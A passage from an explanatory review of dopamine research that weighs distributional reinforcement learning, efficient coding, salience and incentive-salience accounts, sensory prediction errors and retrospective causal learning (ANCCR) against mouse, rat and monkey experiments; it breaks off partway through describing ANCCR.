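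Average firing mainly separated rewarded odours from unrewarded ones, as a code for mean value should. But the pattern of activity across neurons also separated fixed rewards from variable ones. Two odours with the same reward distribution produced more similar patterns than two odours with the same mean and different spreads. A decoder trained to tell one fixed-reward odour from one variable-reward odour could also tell the other fixed and variable pair apart, so the neurons carried some signal for variability that did not depend on the smell. The signal was strongest in the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens. It was a property of the population more than of single neurons, since fewer individual neurons in the preprint tracked variance than the researchers would have expected from odour coding alone.

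Lowet and colleagues then asked whether this signal depends on dopamine. Before training, they injected one side of the brain with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons connected to the lower striatum. In five mice, the damaged side later distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours as well as the healthy side did, but it separated fixed from variable odours less well. Dopamine thus seems to matter for representing spread. It is less clear why the damaged side still represented mean value. Some dopamine neurons may have survived, or the healthy side may have passed on the information through the cortex. The preprint also leaves open the possibility that learning the mean does not need dopamine at all. The loss was not perfectly selective, since the damaged side also identified individual odours less accurately, mostly because it confused fixed odours with variable ones.

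The striatum has two main types of output neuron, D1 and D2. Connections onto D1 neurons strengthen more when dopamine rises, and those onto D2 neurons strengthen more when it falls. In the model that Lowet and colleagues propose, D1 neurons therefore learn optimistic reward predictions and D2 neurons learn pessimistic ones. D2 neurons also fire less when the predicted reward is larger.

The model can be tested with the values in the earlier table. An optimistic predictor values the variable odour at 5.6 and the fixed odour at 4, so the variable odour is further from an unrewarded odour. A pessimistic predictor values the variable odour at 2.4, so it is closer to the unrewarded odour than the fixed odour is. Calcium imaging of 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons found both arrangements, each in the cell type the model predicted. Exciting or silencing the two types with light also changed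 the mice's licking in ways that matched the model. A version that uses quantiles instead of expectiles did about as well, so these experiments do not settle which statistic the brain learns.

In an earlier analysis from the same laboratory, *A striatal probabilistic population code for reward underlies distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2022) reported that striatal activity in nine mice fitted a probabilistic population code better than either expectiles or quantiles. In such a code, many neurons jointly represent the distribution, and no neuron needs to encode a particular expectile. The result supports the claim that the striatum represents distributions but conflicts with the usual account of how it does so.

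The brain could also track the spread of rewards without representing their whole distribution. Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, described a model that learns only two quantities. Its D1 neurons learn from good surprises and its D2 neurons from bad ones, so the difference between them estimates the mean and their sum estimates the spread. A mouse with such a system could also distinguish the fixed odours from the variable ones. Lowet and colleagues found that their own model explained the effects of light stimulation on licking better than this one did. They also decoded complete reward distributions from striatal activity, but the task used only three, so a decoder could get the shape right by recognising which one applied. Tasks in which several distributions share both a mean and a variance would be a harder test.

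Some evidence for uncertainty signals in the striatum predates the mouse work. The 2016 study *Neurons in the primate dorsal striatum signal the uncertainty of object–reward associations* found 45 neurons with such signals in monkeys, near the band of nerve fibres that runs through the striatum. The mouse work adds the link to dopamine and a specific account of the two cell types.

### Reward size and reward timing

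A prediction can also be wrong about when a reward will come. Discounting combines size and delay into one number, so different futures can have the same value. With γ at 0.5 per second, 1 drop after one second and 4 drops after three seconds are both worth 0.5. A second predictor with γ at 0.9 values them at 0.9 and about 2.9. A population of neurons with different discount rates could therefore preserve timing information that is lost with a single rate.

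Masset and colleagues (2025) reported in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that dopamine neurons in mice discounted future rewards at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another. This correlation suggests that the rate is a stable property of the cell. The findings also fit the suggestion by Campbell and colleagues that a mixture of discount rates could produce more patient choices.

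Sousa (2024) combined the two kinds of variety in a model called time-magnitude reinforcement learning, which learns the joint distribution of reward sizes and delays. Separate distributions would lose the information about which sizes go with which delays. Suppose one cue leads to a small reward soon or a large reward late, with equal odds, and another leads to a large reward soon or a small reward late, also with equal odds. Both cues have the same mix of sizes and the same mix of delays, but a hungry animal that can't wait long for a meal should much prefer the second. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones* summarises related recordings, in which some dopamine neurons specialised in early or late rewards and others in optimistic or cautious predictions. Timing strengthens the case for a richer code, since an animal has obvious uses for knowing when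 food will arrive.

### Other explanations for the same variety

Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, predicted similar neurons from a different starting point, efficient coding, which has long been used to study vision and hearing. They asked how a limited number of neurons, with a limited number of spikes, could transmit the most information about rewards. The best arrangement spreads the neurons' response curves across the range of rewards that occur, so reversal points should vary even if no neuron learns more from good surprises than from bad ones.

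Efficient coding also explains the correlation that Dabney and colleagues relied on. Each neuron in the model has an S-shaped response curve. A neuron with a high reversal point increases its firing for fewer rewards, so it can have a higher maximum rate and still stay within the same limit on total spikes. Suppose all neurons normally fire at 10 spikes a second. A neuron with a maximum of 15 is two-thirds of the way up its curve, where the curve flattens, so it responds weakly to good surprises. A neuron with a maximum of 40 is a quarter of the way up, where the curve is getting steeper, so it responds strongly to them. The shape of the curves therefore makes neurons with high reversal points look optimistic.

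Schütt and colleagues tested the theory on the same mouse neurons. As it predicts, neurons with higher reversal points had higher maximum responses and more gradual response curves. Distributional TD learning does not predict either finding without extra assumptions. In recordings from monkeys, 31 of 40 neurons responded more steeply when rewards clustered around the middle of their range than when they were evenly spread, which also fits the theory. But Schütt and colleagues fitted several of the model's parameters to the data, and the curves in mice were shallower than the model predicts.

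Brain imaging gives efficient coding some support in humans. Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, found steeper responses to prediction errors when rewards varied less, as a code that adapts to the range of likely rewards should produce. But imaging of whole regions cannot show whether individual neurons differ in optimism, so the result doesn't count against distributional learning.

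An even simpler explanation needs only a response that levels off for large rewards. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, replaced the reward R in the usual learning rule with

U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

This calculation, called divisive normalisation, also describes many neurons in the visual system. Here σ is the reward size at which the response reaches half its maximum, and n controls how sharply the response rises. Each simulated neuron has one learning rate for all errors, but σ differs between neurons.

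With n = 2 and σ = 2, the cue's two possible rewards, 2 and 6, produce responses of 0.5 and 0.9. The neuron learns their average, 0.7, which is the response to a reward of about 3.1. This is below the mean reward of 4, so the neuron appears pessimistic. If σ is 10, the reversal point is about 4.2, so the neuron appears mildly optimistic. Louie simulated 40 such neurons and reproduced the varied reversal points, their correlation with relative steepness and the decoded distributions.

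The experiments on fixed and variable odours do not exclude this explanation. The neuron with σ = 2 learns a value of 0.8 for a guaranteed reward of 4 and 0.7 for the variable cue, while the neuron with σ = 10 learns a higher value for the variable cue. A mixed population would distinguish the cues, with some neurons responding more to the fixed cue and others more to the variable one. Lowet and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against a population that learns only the average amount of water, but weaker evidence for unequal learning rates in particular. Their findings on D1 and D2 neurons are better evidence for unequal rates, because they connect the optimistic and pessimistic patterns to cell types that are known to learn differently from rises and falls in dopamine.

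*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* found that divisive normalisation poorly explained how people valued options they had learned about, and noted that there is little neural evidence for it in the brain's valuation system. This weakens the case for it as a general theory of value, but doesn't rule it out for dopamine neurons, because people's choices can't reveal each neuron's response curve.

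The opposition between D1 and D2 neurons may have another purpose. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, developed a model in which one pathway emphasises an action's good outcomes and the other its bad outcomes. In the model, dopamine amplifies whichever pathway suits the current environment. The two pathways improve choices without having to store a distribution.

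Some of the variety among dopamine neurons may also reflect where they send their signals. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that groups of neurons differed in how they encoded rewards and behaviour, and that those connected to different parts of the striatum carried distinct signals. Here "distributional" refers to how information is divided among groups of neurons, which is a separate matter from whether they learn reward probabilities. In a related proposal, different neurons signal prediction errors about different features of a task.

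These explanations overlap. Schütt and colleagues propose a rule for positioning each neuron that closely resembles distributional learning. The neuron's midpoint moves up after larger rewards and down after smaller ones, by unequal steps, until it reaches a quantile. Louie presents normalisation as a possible mechanism for distributional learning. In both models the population has information about the reward distribution, so the open questions are what produces the differences between neurons and whether the rest of the brain uses them. Dabney and colleagues suggested an experiment that bears on both questions. If optogenetic stimulation selectively activated the optimistic neurons, it should distort the distribution the animal learns and change the animal's choices between safe and risky rewards.

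### An idea borrowed from AI

Unlike TD learning, which has roots in research on animals, distributional learning came to neuroscience directly from AI. Dabney had helped develop modern versions of the algorithm, which at least doubled performance in some deep learning systems, before he and his colleagues looked for it in the brain. Other researchers had already seen signs of it in their data. They had noticed that dopamine neurons weight good and bad surprises differently, but had treated this as noise or as a problem for the prediction error theory. One early study of reward probability mentioned the variation only in a footnote.

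In Harvard MCB's *How Brains (and AI) Use Variability in Rewards to Bolster Learning*, Adam Lowet and Naoshige Uchida describe this as evolution finding some of the principles that computer scientists discovered later. The AI work clearly helped neuroscientists make predictions that they would otherwise have been slow to test. But an algorithm's success in AI is weak evidence that the brain uses it, because researchers can compare many algorithms with the brain, and a match attracts more attention than a failure. The evidence has to come from specific predictions, such as the correlation between steepness and reversal point, but efficient coding now explains that correlation too.

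Even if the brain and artificial networks use the same algorithm, they may benefit from it differently. Artificial networks benefit partly by forming richer internal representations. For example, when networks were trained on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, researchers could reconstruct the game's screen much better from the final layer of a distributional network than from that of a standard one. Lowet and colleagues' toxin experiment is a possible parallel, since the side of the striatum with less dopamine also represented odours less distinctly. But losing dopamine neurons removes every signal they carry, so the poorer odour coding might have nothing to do with distributions.

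The match also applies only to systems that learn to predict value, and not every reward-trained system does. Developers can train a language model with a distributional critic, but if they use REINFORCE with a simple average as its baseline, there is no set of optimistic and pessimistic predictors to compare with dopamine neurons.

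## Does dopamine signal importance rather than reward?

If dopamine signals a TD error, which can be positive or negative, bad surprises should lower it and neutral events should not change it. Yet some dopamine neurons fire more when a monkey expects a puff of air in the face, and a harmless new noise raises dopamine in mice. Some researchers therefore think dopamine signals salience, meaning how much an event stands out or matters, whether good or bad. This differs from the theory of incentive salience, in which dopamine makes cues attractive but does not produce pleasure. The salience theory is about which events raise dopamine, while incentive salience is about how dopamine affects behaviour, so either could be true without the other. A signed reward error can explain more of the evidence than it might seem, but not all of it.

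### Neurons that respond to good and bad news alike

In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) recorded 103 dopamine neurons in two monkeys. In some blocks of trials, three pictures signalled a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of apple juice. In other blocks, pictures signalled the same chances of an airpuff to the face. The monkeys licked more when juice was more likely and blinked more when an airpuff was more likely, so they had learned what the pictures meant.

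| Event | Neurons that fired less | Neurons that fired more | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture that always preceded an airpuff | 24 | 38 | 41 |
| Airpuff without warning | 47 | 11 | 45 |

The 24 neurons in the first row behaved as the reward-error account requires, firing most when juice was certain and least when an airpuff was certain. The 38 neurons that fired more did not fit the account, because their average response grew with the probability of the outcome whether it was juice or an airpuff.

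The neurons that an airpuff excited did not respond when an expected airpuff failed to arrive. This is evidence against their signaling an unsigned error, meaning the size of a surprise regardless of its direction, because a missing airpuff is also a surprise. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggested that the responses to pictures reflect motivational salience, the power of a cue to attract attention because something good or bad may follow. The size of these responses was related to how quickly the monkeys looked at the picture. Matsumoto and Hikosaka doubted that motivational salience also explains the responses to airpuffs.

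The excited neurons tended to lie in the upper, outer part of a midbrain region called the substantia nigra. Dopamine neurons in that part connect mainly to the upper striatum. The inhibited neurons lay lower and closer to the midline, including in the ventral tegmental area, where neurons connect mainly to the lower striatum. In *Dopamine in motivational control*, Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010) built on this finding to propose that several types of dopamine neuron serve different brain networks. The division is not clean, because many neurons fitted neither type and the classification changed between pictures and airpuffs.

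### Shocks and sugar in the nucleus accumbens

The TD account of the main reward pathway could still hold if salience signals came only from neurons outside it. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues challenged the account within that pathway in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency* (2021). They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the core, or central part, of the nucleus accumbens, the region where reward errors seem clearest.

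When mice learned to poke their noses into a port for sugar, their dopamine response to the cue grew and their response to the sugar shrank, as temporal difference learning predicts. But electric shocks to the feet also raised dopamine, and stronger shocks raised it more. Dopamine also rose more with larger volumes of either sugar water or bitter quinine.

In the most telling test, mice that had learned to poke for sugar when they heard a sound suddenly got a shock instead. If dopamine signaled reward prediction error, it should have fallen sharply, because the mice expected sugar and got pain, but it rose. The next time the sound came on, it produced a larger dopamine response than before, though it now predicted something worse. The mice soon stopped poking, so they had learned that the outcome was bad.

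Missing shocks are less of a problem for the reward-error account. The experimenters trained mice to expect a shock after a tone, then delivered it on only 80% of trials. If a shock has a value of −1, a well-trained mouse expects −0.8. A missing shock then gives a reward error of 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8, and a delivered shock gives −1 − (−0.8) = −0.2. Dopamine did rise when the shock was missing, as it should if dopamine signals a reward error. Kutlu and colleagues count this rise against prediction errors, but the version they were testing treats a shock as a positive event. However, a reward error can't explain why dopamine rose even more when the shock arrived. An unsigned error can't explain this either, since it would be 0.8 for the missing shock and only 0.2 for the delivered one. The comparison is imperfect because a missing shock has no sharp onset, so the response to it may be more spread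 out in time.

Kutlu and colleagues propose that dopamine tracks perceived salience, which they define as the intensity of a stimulus multiplied by the attention the animal pays to it. Attention rises with novelty, so the signal should fade with repetition. After 50 mild shocks, the dopamine response had fallen to baseline. A stronger shock then raised it only to about the level of the response to the first mild one. In their model, a Rescorla-Wagner prediction error drives learning, while dopamine tracks perceived salience. They acknowledge that prediction error and perceived salience often move together when the outcome is a reward, which would explain why decades of experiments with juice supported the error account.

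They also stimulated dopamine fibres at the moment when an expected shock failed to arrive. If dopamine signalled "better than expected", this should have helped the mice lose their fear of the tone. Instead it kept the fear from fading. But Salinas-Hernández and colleagues had reported in 2018 that exciting dopamine neurons in the midbrain at the same moment made fear fade faster, as it should if dopamine signals reward prediction error. Until someone explains the difference, neither result can settle whether dopamine signals importance or reward.

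### Why a familiar sound is harder to learn about

Animals are slower to learn what a cue predicts if they have already encountered it many times with no consequence. Psychologists call this latent inhibition, and standard TD learning does not explain it. If a tone has a value of 0 and nothing follows it, every prediction error is 0, so the tone's value does not change and later learning should run at the normal speed.

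In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, Kutlu, Zachry, Melugin and colleagues (2022) tested whether dopamine is responsible for latent inhibition. Mice heard a tone or saw a light 33 times in each of four sessions. The experimenters then paired this familiar cue with a shock, and did the same with a new cue. In the first session with shocks, the mice froze less at the familiar cue than at the new one, and it produced a smaller dopamine response. Both differences disappeared by the second session, and also when the mice received the shocks in a different chamber from the one where they had got used to the cue.

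The experimenters then changed dopamine during the early, harmless presentations. Stimulating dopamine fibres in the accumbens abolished latent inhibition, and silencing them strengthened it. Dopamine during a cue therefore affected how easily the mice learned about that cue days later, as if dopamine set a learning rate. The groups were small, with six stimulated and four silenced mice. Stimulation between the cues also abolished latent inhibition, so stimulation may have changed how the mice processed the chamber rather than their attention to the cue.

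Even if attention is the right explanation, prediction errors may control that attention. In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's 1980 theory, animals attend less to a cue as they get better at predicting what follows it. As an animal learns that nothing follows a harmless tone, its attention to the tone falls.

### A fast burst before the value signal

The main defence of the reward-error account depends on timing. *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling* (Schultz, 2016) argues that the dopamine response begins with a very brief burst, when the brain has detected an event but not yet identified it, and then changes to reflect the event's value. Responses to loud noises, new objects and airpuffs belong mostly to the early burst, and Schultz thinks they reflect the physical impact of these events rather than their unpleasantness.

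The early and later parts of the dopamine response usually overlap because animals recognise simple cues quickly, but they separate when recognition is slow. In one task, monkeys had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and clearer motion meant a better chance of reward. The early burst was the same whether that chance was about 50% or 99%, while the later response grew as the chance increased.

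Schultz also explains that neutral or unpleasant cues produce larger early bursts when they are more intense or more closely resemble a reward cue. In one experiment, a picture that predicted an airpuff activated 16% of dopamine neurons when the reward cue was a sound, and 65% when the reward cue was also a picture. An animal that mistakes a harmless object for a possible reward loses little, because the value signal arrives in time to cancel most actions, but an animal that responds late to real food could lose it.

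Matsumoto and Hikosaka used pictures for both juice and airpuffs, so resemblance between the pictures could account for some of the excitation they saw. But it doesn't easily explain why the neurons fired more when an airpuff was more likely, because a burst that comes before the monkey has identified the picture can't depend on what the picture predicts.

Novelty is easier to fit into a TD model. Schultz points out that a new object is a possible reward until the animal finds out otherwise. Suppose, then, that a new tone starts with a value of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first tone produces an error of +0.4. No reward follows, so the value drops to 0.2, and the next two tones produce errors of 0.2 and 0.1. The model therefore produces a burst that fades with repetition, without a separate salience signal.

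But the same assumption makes the wrong prediction about latent inhibition with shocks. If the shock is worth −1, one pairing lowers the new tone's value from 0.4 to −0.3 and a fully familiar tone's value from 0 to −0.5, so the mouse should fear the familiar tone more. Kutlu and colleagues found the opposite. They also found that larger dopamine responses early in training were associated with faster fear learning. After long training, however, the response to the fear cue fell below baseline, as expected of a value signal.

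### Threats in the tail of the striatum

Another reply is that dopamine neurons that project to different brain regions have different functions. The best example is the rearmost part of the striatum, called the tail. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) reports that dopamine activity there increased with the novelty and intensity of events but did not reflect the value of rewards. Animals avoided a choice that triggered stimulation of the dopamine fibres there. When the researchers destroyed these neurons, animals still backed away from a new or intense stimulus at first but did not learn to keep avoiding it.

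In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) mapped dopamine responses across the striatum by recording from one site in each of 66 mice. Water raised dopamine across much of the striatum. Louder tones raised it in the tail but lowered it towards the front, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all striatal dopamine tracks salience.

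They then let thirsty mice look for water in an arena containing a "monster", an object that charged noisily when the mice came too close. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose sharply when the monster charged but did not respond to water, while dopamine in the neighbouring part of the striatum responded to water but not to the monster. Mice with larger dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum avoided the monster more (R = 0.69).

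Dopamine signals in the tail may still be prediction errors, but for external threats rather than reward. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) describe them this way, and Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) report such an error while animals learn to fear a cue. If so, the arithmetic of TD learning could apply in the tail even though the errors would not be reward prediction errors.

Differences between pathways can therefore explain many dopamine responses to unpleasant events, but not the shock responses that Kutlu and colleagues found in the accumbens core, where the reward-error account is supposed to work best.

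### Wanting without liking

Salience, as used so far, applies to both good and bad events. Incentive salience is the pull that a cue or reward exerts on behaviour. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, the psychologists who proposed the concept, call this pull "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. They have used the distinction to explain why people with addictions can crave drugs they no longer enjoy.

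Berridge and Robinson used rats' facial expressions to measure liking. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste bitter quinine, much as human babies do. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), the researchers used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum. Rats with such damage will starve even with food beside them, but they still licked their lips normally when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a taste that had preceded illness.

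These results are strong evidence against the popular idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. They do not contradict the reward-error hypothesis, which does not require prediction errors to feel pleasant. The newly learned taste aversion is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because it shows that some values can change with almost no dopamine, but learning about illness may use a different system from learning about cues for food.

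A better test of incentive salience is whether dopamine changes behaviour before the animal has had time to learn anything. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into rats' nucleus accumbens. When a cue for sugar came on, the rats pressed a lever for sugar much more than usual, although no sugar arrived during the test. Their lip-licking at the taste of sugar did not increase. A pure teaching signal can't explain the extra pressing, because it affects only later behaviour. But dopamine could both carry a TD error and boost current actions, as it does in Jaskir and Frank's model.

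### A disgusting cue that became attractive

The strongest challenge to the idea of stored values came from *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"* (2013), by Mike Robinson and Berridge. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage just before the experimenters squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into its mouth. Rats find this disgusting, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and gnawed at it. They received no salt water during this test, so they had only ever experienced its taste as disgusting.

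A stored TD value cannot change in this way. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −1. A TD learner changes this number only after experiencing what follows the lever, so when the lever reappears, its value is still −1. If salty water is now worth +1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first taste would raise the lever's value only to 0, and the second taste would make it positive.

Two simple repairs to the learner also fail. Storing a separate value for each bodily state, such as "lever when short of salt", doesn't help because the rats had never encountered the lever in that state, so there was no positive value to look up. Multiplying the stored value by the strength of the current need works for hunger and food, but the lever's stored value is −1, which stays negative when multiplied by any positive number, so the lever would still be repulsive.

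What does work is to remember *what* the lever predicts and calculate its value on the spot:

value now = chance of salt × what salt is worth to the body now

With a chance of 1, the value goes from −1 to +1 as soon as the body needs salt. This is a simple case of model-based learning, in which the animal uses knowledge of what leads to what. TD learning could still supply part of the calculation by learning separate predictions for salt, water and sugar, which the brain then weights by current needs. Dudhabhate and Costa describe recent proposals that dopamine neurons work with several value functions in parallel, which would make this weighting possible.

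It is less clear that dopamine bursts track the rats' new attraction to the salt cue. Robinson and Berridge found more activity in the ventral tegmental area and accumbens of salt-deprived rats, but they used a chemical marker of recently active cells, which can't show whether there was a burst at the cue. In 2016, Cone, Fortin and colleagues measured rapid dopamine release in a related experiment. In salt-deprived rats, the taste of salt raised dopamine even if they had never tasted it in that state. A cue for salt raised dopamine only after the rats had experienced the cue and the salt together while deprived. A TD learner with separate values for each bodily state would respond the same way. Something other than dopamine bursts may therefore cause part of the rats' immediate attraction to the cue.

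Hunger gives a different result. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained rats to expect a food pellet after a tone, then let them eat their fill for half an hour. The tone immediately produced less dopamine in the accumbens core, before the rats had any chance to relearn its value. The drop was the same whether they had filled up on those pellets or on ordinary chow. If the rats were working out what the pellet was now worth, eating pellets should have reduced dopamine more than eating chow. A simpler explanation is that fullness reduces the response to food cues in general, and a multiplier is enough to produce that effect.

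Although the rats were full, the pellet still produced as much dopamine as before, and the dopamine response to the tone recovered after a few more pairings. Robke and colleagues conclude that neither a pure TD model nor a pure model-based one fits. By contrast, Dudhabhate and Costa cite a study in which devaluing a particular reward immediately reduced the dopamine response to it.

### What a signed reward error can absorb

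Temporal difference learning can explain some of these findings with only a change in what counts as value. A learner that starts out expecting new things to be rewarding will show a fading dopamine burst to a harmless noise. The absence of an expected shock is better than predicted, so dopamine should rise. Hunger can scale a stored value, and the error formula can accommodate even the salt-deprived rats if the brain recalculates the values used in it.

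The dopamine rise in the accumbens core when a shock replaces sugar is different, because no reasonable assignment of values makes the shock better than expected. A brief detection burst might explain the response to the shock, but not the larger response to the sound that then predicted it. The neurons that fired more as an airpuff became more likely can't be signalling a reward error either, though they may belong to a separate threat or attention system.

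If dopamine signals salience, it is hard to explain why dopamine neurons go quiet when a thirsty monkey doesn't get the juice it expects. The missing juice matters to the monkey and should attract its attention. Chang and colleagues also weakened rats' predictions by artificially pausing dopamine neurons, and a signal of importance alone doesn't explain why the predictions weakened rather than strengthened.

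## Does dopamine carry errors about more than reward, and is temporal difference learning the right model?

In standard TD learning, every prediction is about the total reward to come, so a rat that expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk it likes just as much has made no error. Yet dopamine neurons respond to such swaps, and dopamine release in rats also tracks errors in predicting sounds that have never come with a reward. TD learning can explain much of this if the brain runs the same calculation on many predictions at once. A rival theory from 2022 drops this calculation and holds that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. The theory also explains a surprising rule about how the time between rewards affects learning.

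### The wrong kind of reward

In 2017, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in rats working for drops of flavoured milk. Neurons that signalled ordinary reward errors also responded when the flavour changed but the value stayed the same.

The pattern of firing across dopamine neurons may carry information about what was wrong with a prediction, which a burst of firing alone can't convey. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, found that the joint firing of a small group of dopamine neurons in rats indicated which event had violated the prediction. They found similar information in the human midbrain using brain imaging. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, review such studies in both species and conclude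 that brief dopamine signals carry much more than a single value.

### Learning that one sound follows another

Sensory preconditioning is a stricter test than a change of flavour, because a flavour is still part of a reward and the first stage of sensory preconditioning involves no reward. The experimenter plays a rat two neutral sounds in a row, A and then B. Later, B alone comes before food. If the rat then goes to the food port when it hears A, it must have learned in the first stage that B follows A, because A never came before food. A standard TD learner learns nothing in that stage, because without rewards or values every error is zero.

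Melissa Sharpe and colleagues combined this procedure with blocking in 2017. Rats first learned that cue A led to cue X, which normally prevents them from learning that a new cue C, presented together with A, also leads to X. But when the experimenters briefly triggered dopamine neurons as X began, the rats did learn that C led to X. Once X had become a signal for food, they looked for food more during C than during a control cue. Silencing dopamine neurons between two neutral cues weakened learning.

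The stimulation might have given C some value, but *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* makes this unlikely, because the stimulated cues in its experiments gained associations but no value. A harder problem is that artificial bursts might draw attention to the cues or put the brain in a state that permits any kind of learning. In either case, the result would not show that dopamine normally signals errors about neutral events.

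In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) therefore measured natural dopamine release. Fourteen rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and C followed by D, 12 times in all and without food. At first every sound raised dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, and these responses shrank with repetition. They shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they couldn't. When B later came before food, dopamine at the same recording sites showed the usual reward prediction error.

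To test what the difference meant, the experimenters reversed the order in five other rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine responses to B and D returned at once, so the rats had not just got used to those sounds. In six more rats, the experimenters swapped the pairings, so that D followed A and B followed C. Both sounds were familiar and still came second, but dopamine now rose more when they played.

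The swap is the most important result, because a TD learner that predicts only reward could reproduce the others. Suppose a new sound is mildly rewarding, with a bonus of 0.4. On the first trial, the errors at A and B are both 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.5, A gains a value of 0.2 from the bonus that follows it. If the bonus then fades to 0.1, the error at A is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the error at B is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The response to the predicted sound has fallen further, and it would partly recover if B came first. But swapping B and D should change nothing, because they bring the same bonus. The swap result also has the weakest evidence. The comparison for the swapped sounds only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the response built up over one to three seconds, whereas the other responses peaked within a second. Costa and colleagues suggest that the rats needed time to recognise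 the unexpected sound. They also cite earlier evidence that sounds trained this way do not reinforce other behaviour, which counts against the idea that such sounds are rewarding.

In the last stage of the experiment, control rats went to the food port more often for A than for C, as they should if they had inferred that A leads to food. Yet dopamine rose about equally for both sounds. Inactivating the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that animals need for such inferences, lowered the response to A and left the other responses much the same. Part of the response to A therefore seems to reflect inference, but the total measured response does not follow inferred value. The results also don't rule out salience, since a predicted sound is less striking. Costa and colleagues accept this, but reply that the brain can't register an event as unexpected without first making a prediction.

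### Extending the TD error

The simplest repair is to run several TD learners side by side. In Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, each type of reward i, such as food or water, has its own value and its own error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(current)

The animal's overall value is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the current need for that reward. In the salt-deprived rats, only the weight on salt would have to change. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons favour particular rewards. Millidge and colleagues checked this in 19 neurons from one monkey that received juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to pictures that signalled banana and others to pictures that signalled juice. This fits the prediction, though the sample is tiny. The model explains less about chocolate and vanilla milk, since it reserves separate values for the kinds of reward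 most important for survival.

Another repair, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, divides the prediction by features of the situation. Let φᵢ be the strength of feature i, such as a tower on the left, and wᵢ the amount of value it adds. With N neurons, each one signals

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ × (γφᵢ(next) − φᵢ(current))

These errors add up to the ordinary TD error. In one experiment, mice ran through a virtual maze and had to turn towards the side where they had seen more towers. During the run, different dopamine neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position or towers on one side, but nearly all of them responded to the reward at the end. The equation explains this difference because every neuron in the model receives the reward term but only part of the prediction. The model also implies that a neuron tuned to left-hand towers should respond more when the mouse has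 already seen more towers on the left, because another tower there makes a correct choice more likely. Lee and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the recordings.

Neither repair explains errors about neutral sounds, because a sound that predicts no reward adds no value. Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed a more radical one in 2018, in which the learner predicts the features themselves. Machine learning researchers call such a set of predictions a successor representation. For each feature j, let Mⱼ be the discounted amount of that feature still to come. The error is

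δⱼ = fⱼ + γMⱼ(next) − Mⱼ(current)

where fⱼ is the amount of the feature that has just appeared. This is the TD formula with a feature in place of reward. To get a value, the learner multiplies each predicted feature by what it is worth. If vanilla milk replaces chocolate, the error is +1 for vanilla and −1 for chocolate, while the error in value is zero. The two feature errors would also cancel if dopamine neurons simply added them up. But firing can rise much further than it can fall, as Bayer and Glimcher's recordings showed, so the total could still increase.

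Costa and colleagues think their results call for a theory like this, which keeps the arithmetic of TD learning but treats reward as one predicted feature among many. The extra features make the theory harder to test, because with enough of them to choose from, a researcher could interpret almost any response to a surprising event as an error about one of them.

### Looking back from the reward

All these models learn to predict what comes next. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals instead learn by looking back from a reward to what preceded it. Their example is a child who learns that a bell announces the ice cream van. Working out what follows every sound in the street would take a lot of effort, and very few of those sounds lead to ice cream. It is easier to wait for the ice cream and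 then remember what came before it.

The model's name is adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time.
2. When a meaningful event such as a reward occurs, the learner checks how strong the cue's trace is and updates a running average of its strength at rewards.
3. It subtracts the trace's average strength at all times. A bell that rings constantly is in memory at every reward, but only by chance.
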